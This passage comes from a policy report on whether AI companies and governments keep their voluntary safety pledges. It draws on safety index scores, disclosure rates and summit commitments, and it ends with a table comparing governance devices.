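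Scores also fell slightly. Seven of the eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, scored lower in the next edition, in July. Only Meta improved, and Anthropic fell by just 0.01 points. The July edition added a new reviewer and indicators on military use and major safety incidents, so some of the decline may come from changes in measurement.

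Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their weights openly and leave safety controls to customers. That may explain part of Mistral's grade, but the company had still promised to publish a framework.

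Disclosure can be much rarer among companies that made no pledge. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent. According to the Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm gave no comparable figure for American companies, and some developers may have tested privately. Only two of the nine, Z.ai and MiniMax, had signed in Seoul, so the figure is better evidence about disclosure without a pledge than about broken promises.

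The Seoul signatories promised their frameworks voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues say it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of fines may lead companies to write vaguer frameworks.

### Whether governments keep theirs

Nobody seems to have audited as carefully what governments did after the AI summits. Governments kept some of the promises they made at Bletchley Park: they met again, published a joint scientific report and set up safety institutes. When the United States convened the institutes in November 2024, the institutes agreed on six principles for assessing risks. Keeping those promises took some money and staff time. The Paris actions did not include the risk thresholds planned in Seoul, which might have restricted the governments'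 own companies.

The G7 has a longer record. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has scored compliance with summit promises for decades, and the average is roughly three quarters. That figure probably makes the G7 look more effective than it is, because the researchers choose which promises to score and give credit for action that a government may have planned anyway.

Non-binding promises can still be demanding. In 1987 the countries around the North Sea declared that by 1995 they would roughly halve the phosphorus, nitrogen and toxic chemicals they put into it. Many met the target for phosphorus and several of the chemicals, but most missed it for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms. Ministers had set a number and a date, and they met again to review progress. The AI summit declarations have had no comparable numbers, so it would be hard to tell whether a government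 had failed.

A better test of AI pledges would need auditors with access to a company's internal information, and a case in which keeping the pledge would hurt the company's business. The most telling case would be one in which a model crosses its developer's own threshold while a competitor is ahead. If the company stopped and an independent auditor confirmed why, that would be stronger evidence than published frameworks.

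### The devices compared

The ratings below are judgements based on these studies and the cases in the earlier sections. Entries marked "AI" are based on an AI or autonomous weapons case, and those marked "analogy" are based on evidence from another field. Side pledges are the only device with a real compliance record in AI.

| Device | Obligation | Precision | Depth | Coverage | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
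| Weak first text with every state in | None at first (AI) | Low at the summits, medium in the CCW report (AI) | Very low (AI) | High (AI) | Easy, since the texts require little (AI) |
| Linked issues and side payments | High (analogy) | High (analogy) | Medium to high (analogy) | High if outsiders lose the benefits (analogy) | Good while both sides keep paying (analogy) |
| Opt-outs | High for the duties that remain (AI) | Medium (AI) | Low for private companies (AI) | 21 signatories, one ratification (AI) | Unknown; not yet in force (AI) |
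| Side pledges by companies | None in law (AI) | Medium; companies set their own thresholds (AI) | Low to medium (AI) | Most leading American developers, few Chinese ones (AI) | Partial; 12 of 20 published a framework, and four companies weakened pause pledges (AI) |
| Going ahead without the objectors | High (analogy) | High (analogy) | High (analogy) | Low among the leading military powers (AI and analogy) | High until members feel threatened (analogy) |
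| Prior deal among the leading powers | None so far (AI); high in the nuclear treaty (analogy) | Low so far (AI) | Low so far (AI); high for states without nuclear weapons (analogy) | About 90 per cent of the largest AI computing power (AI) | Unknown; no agreed way to check (AI) |
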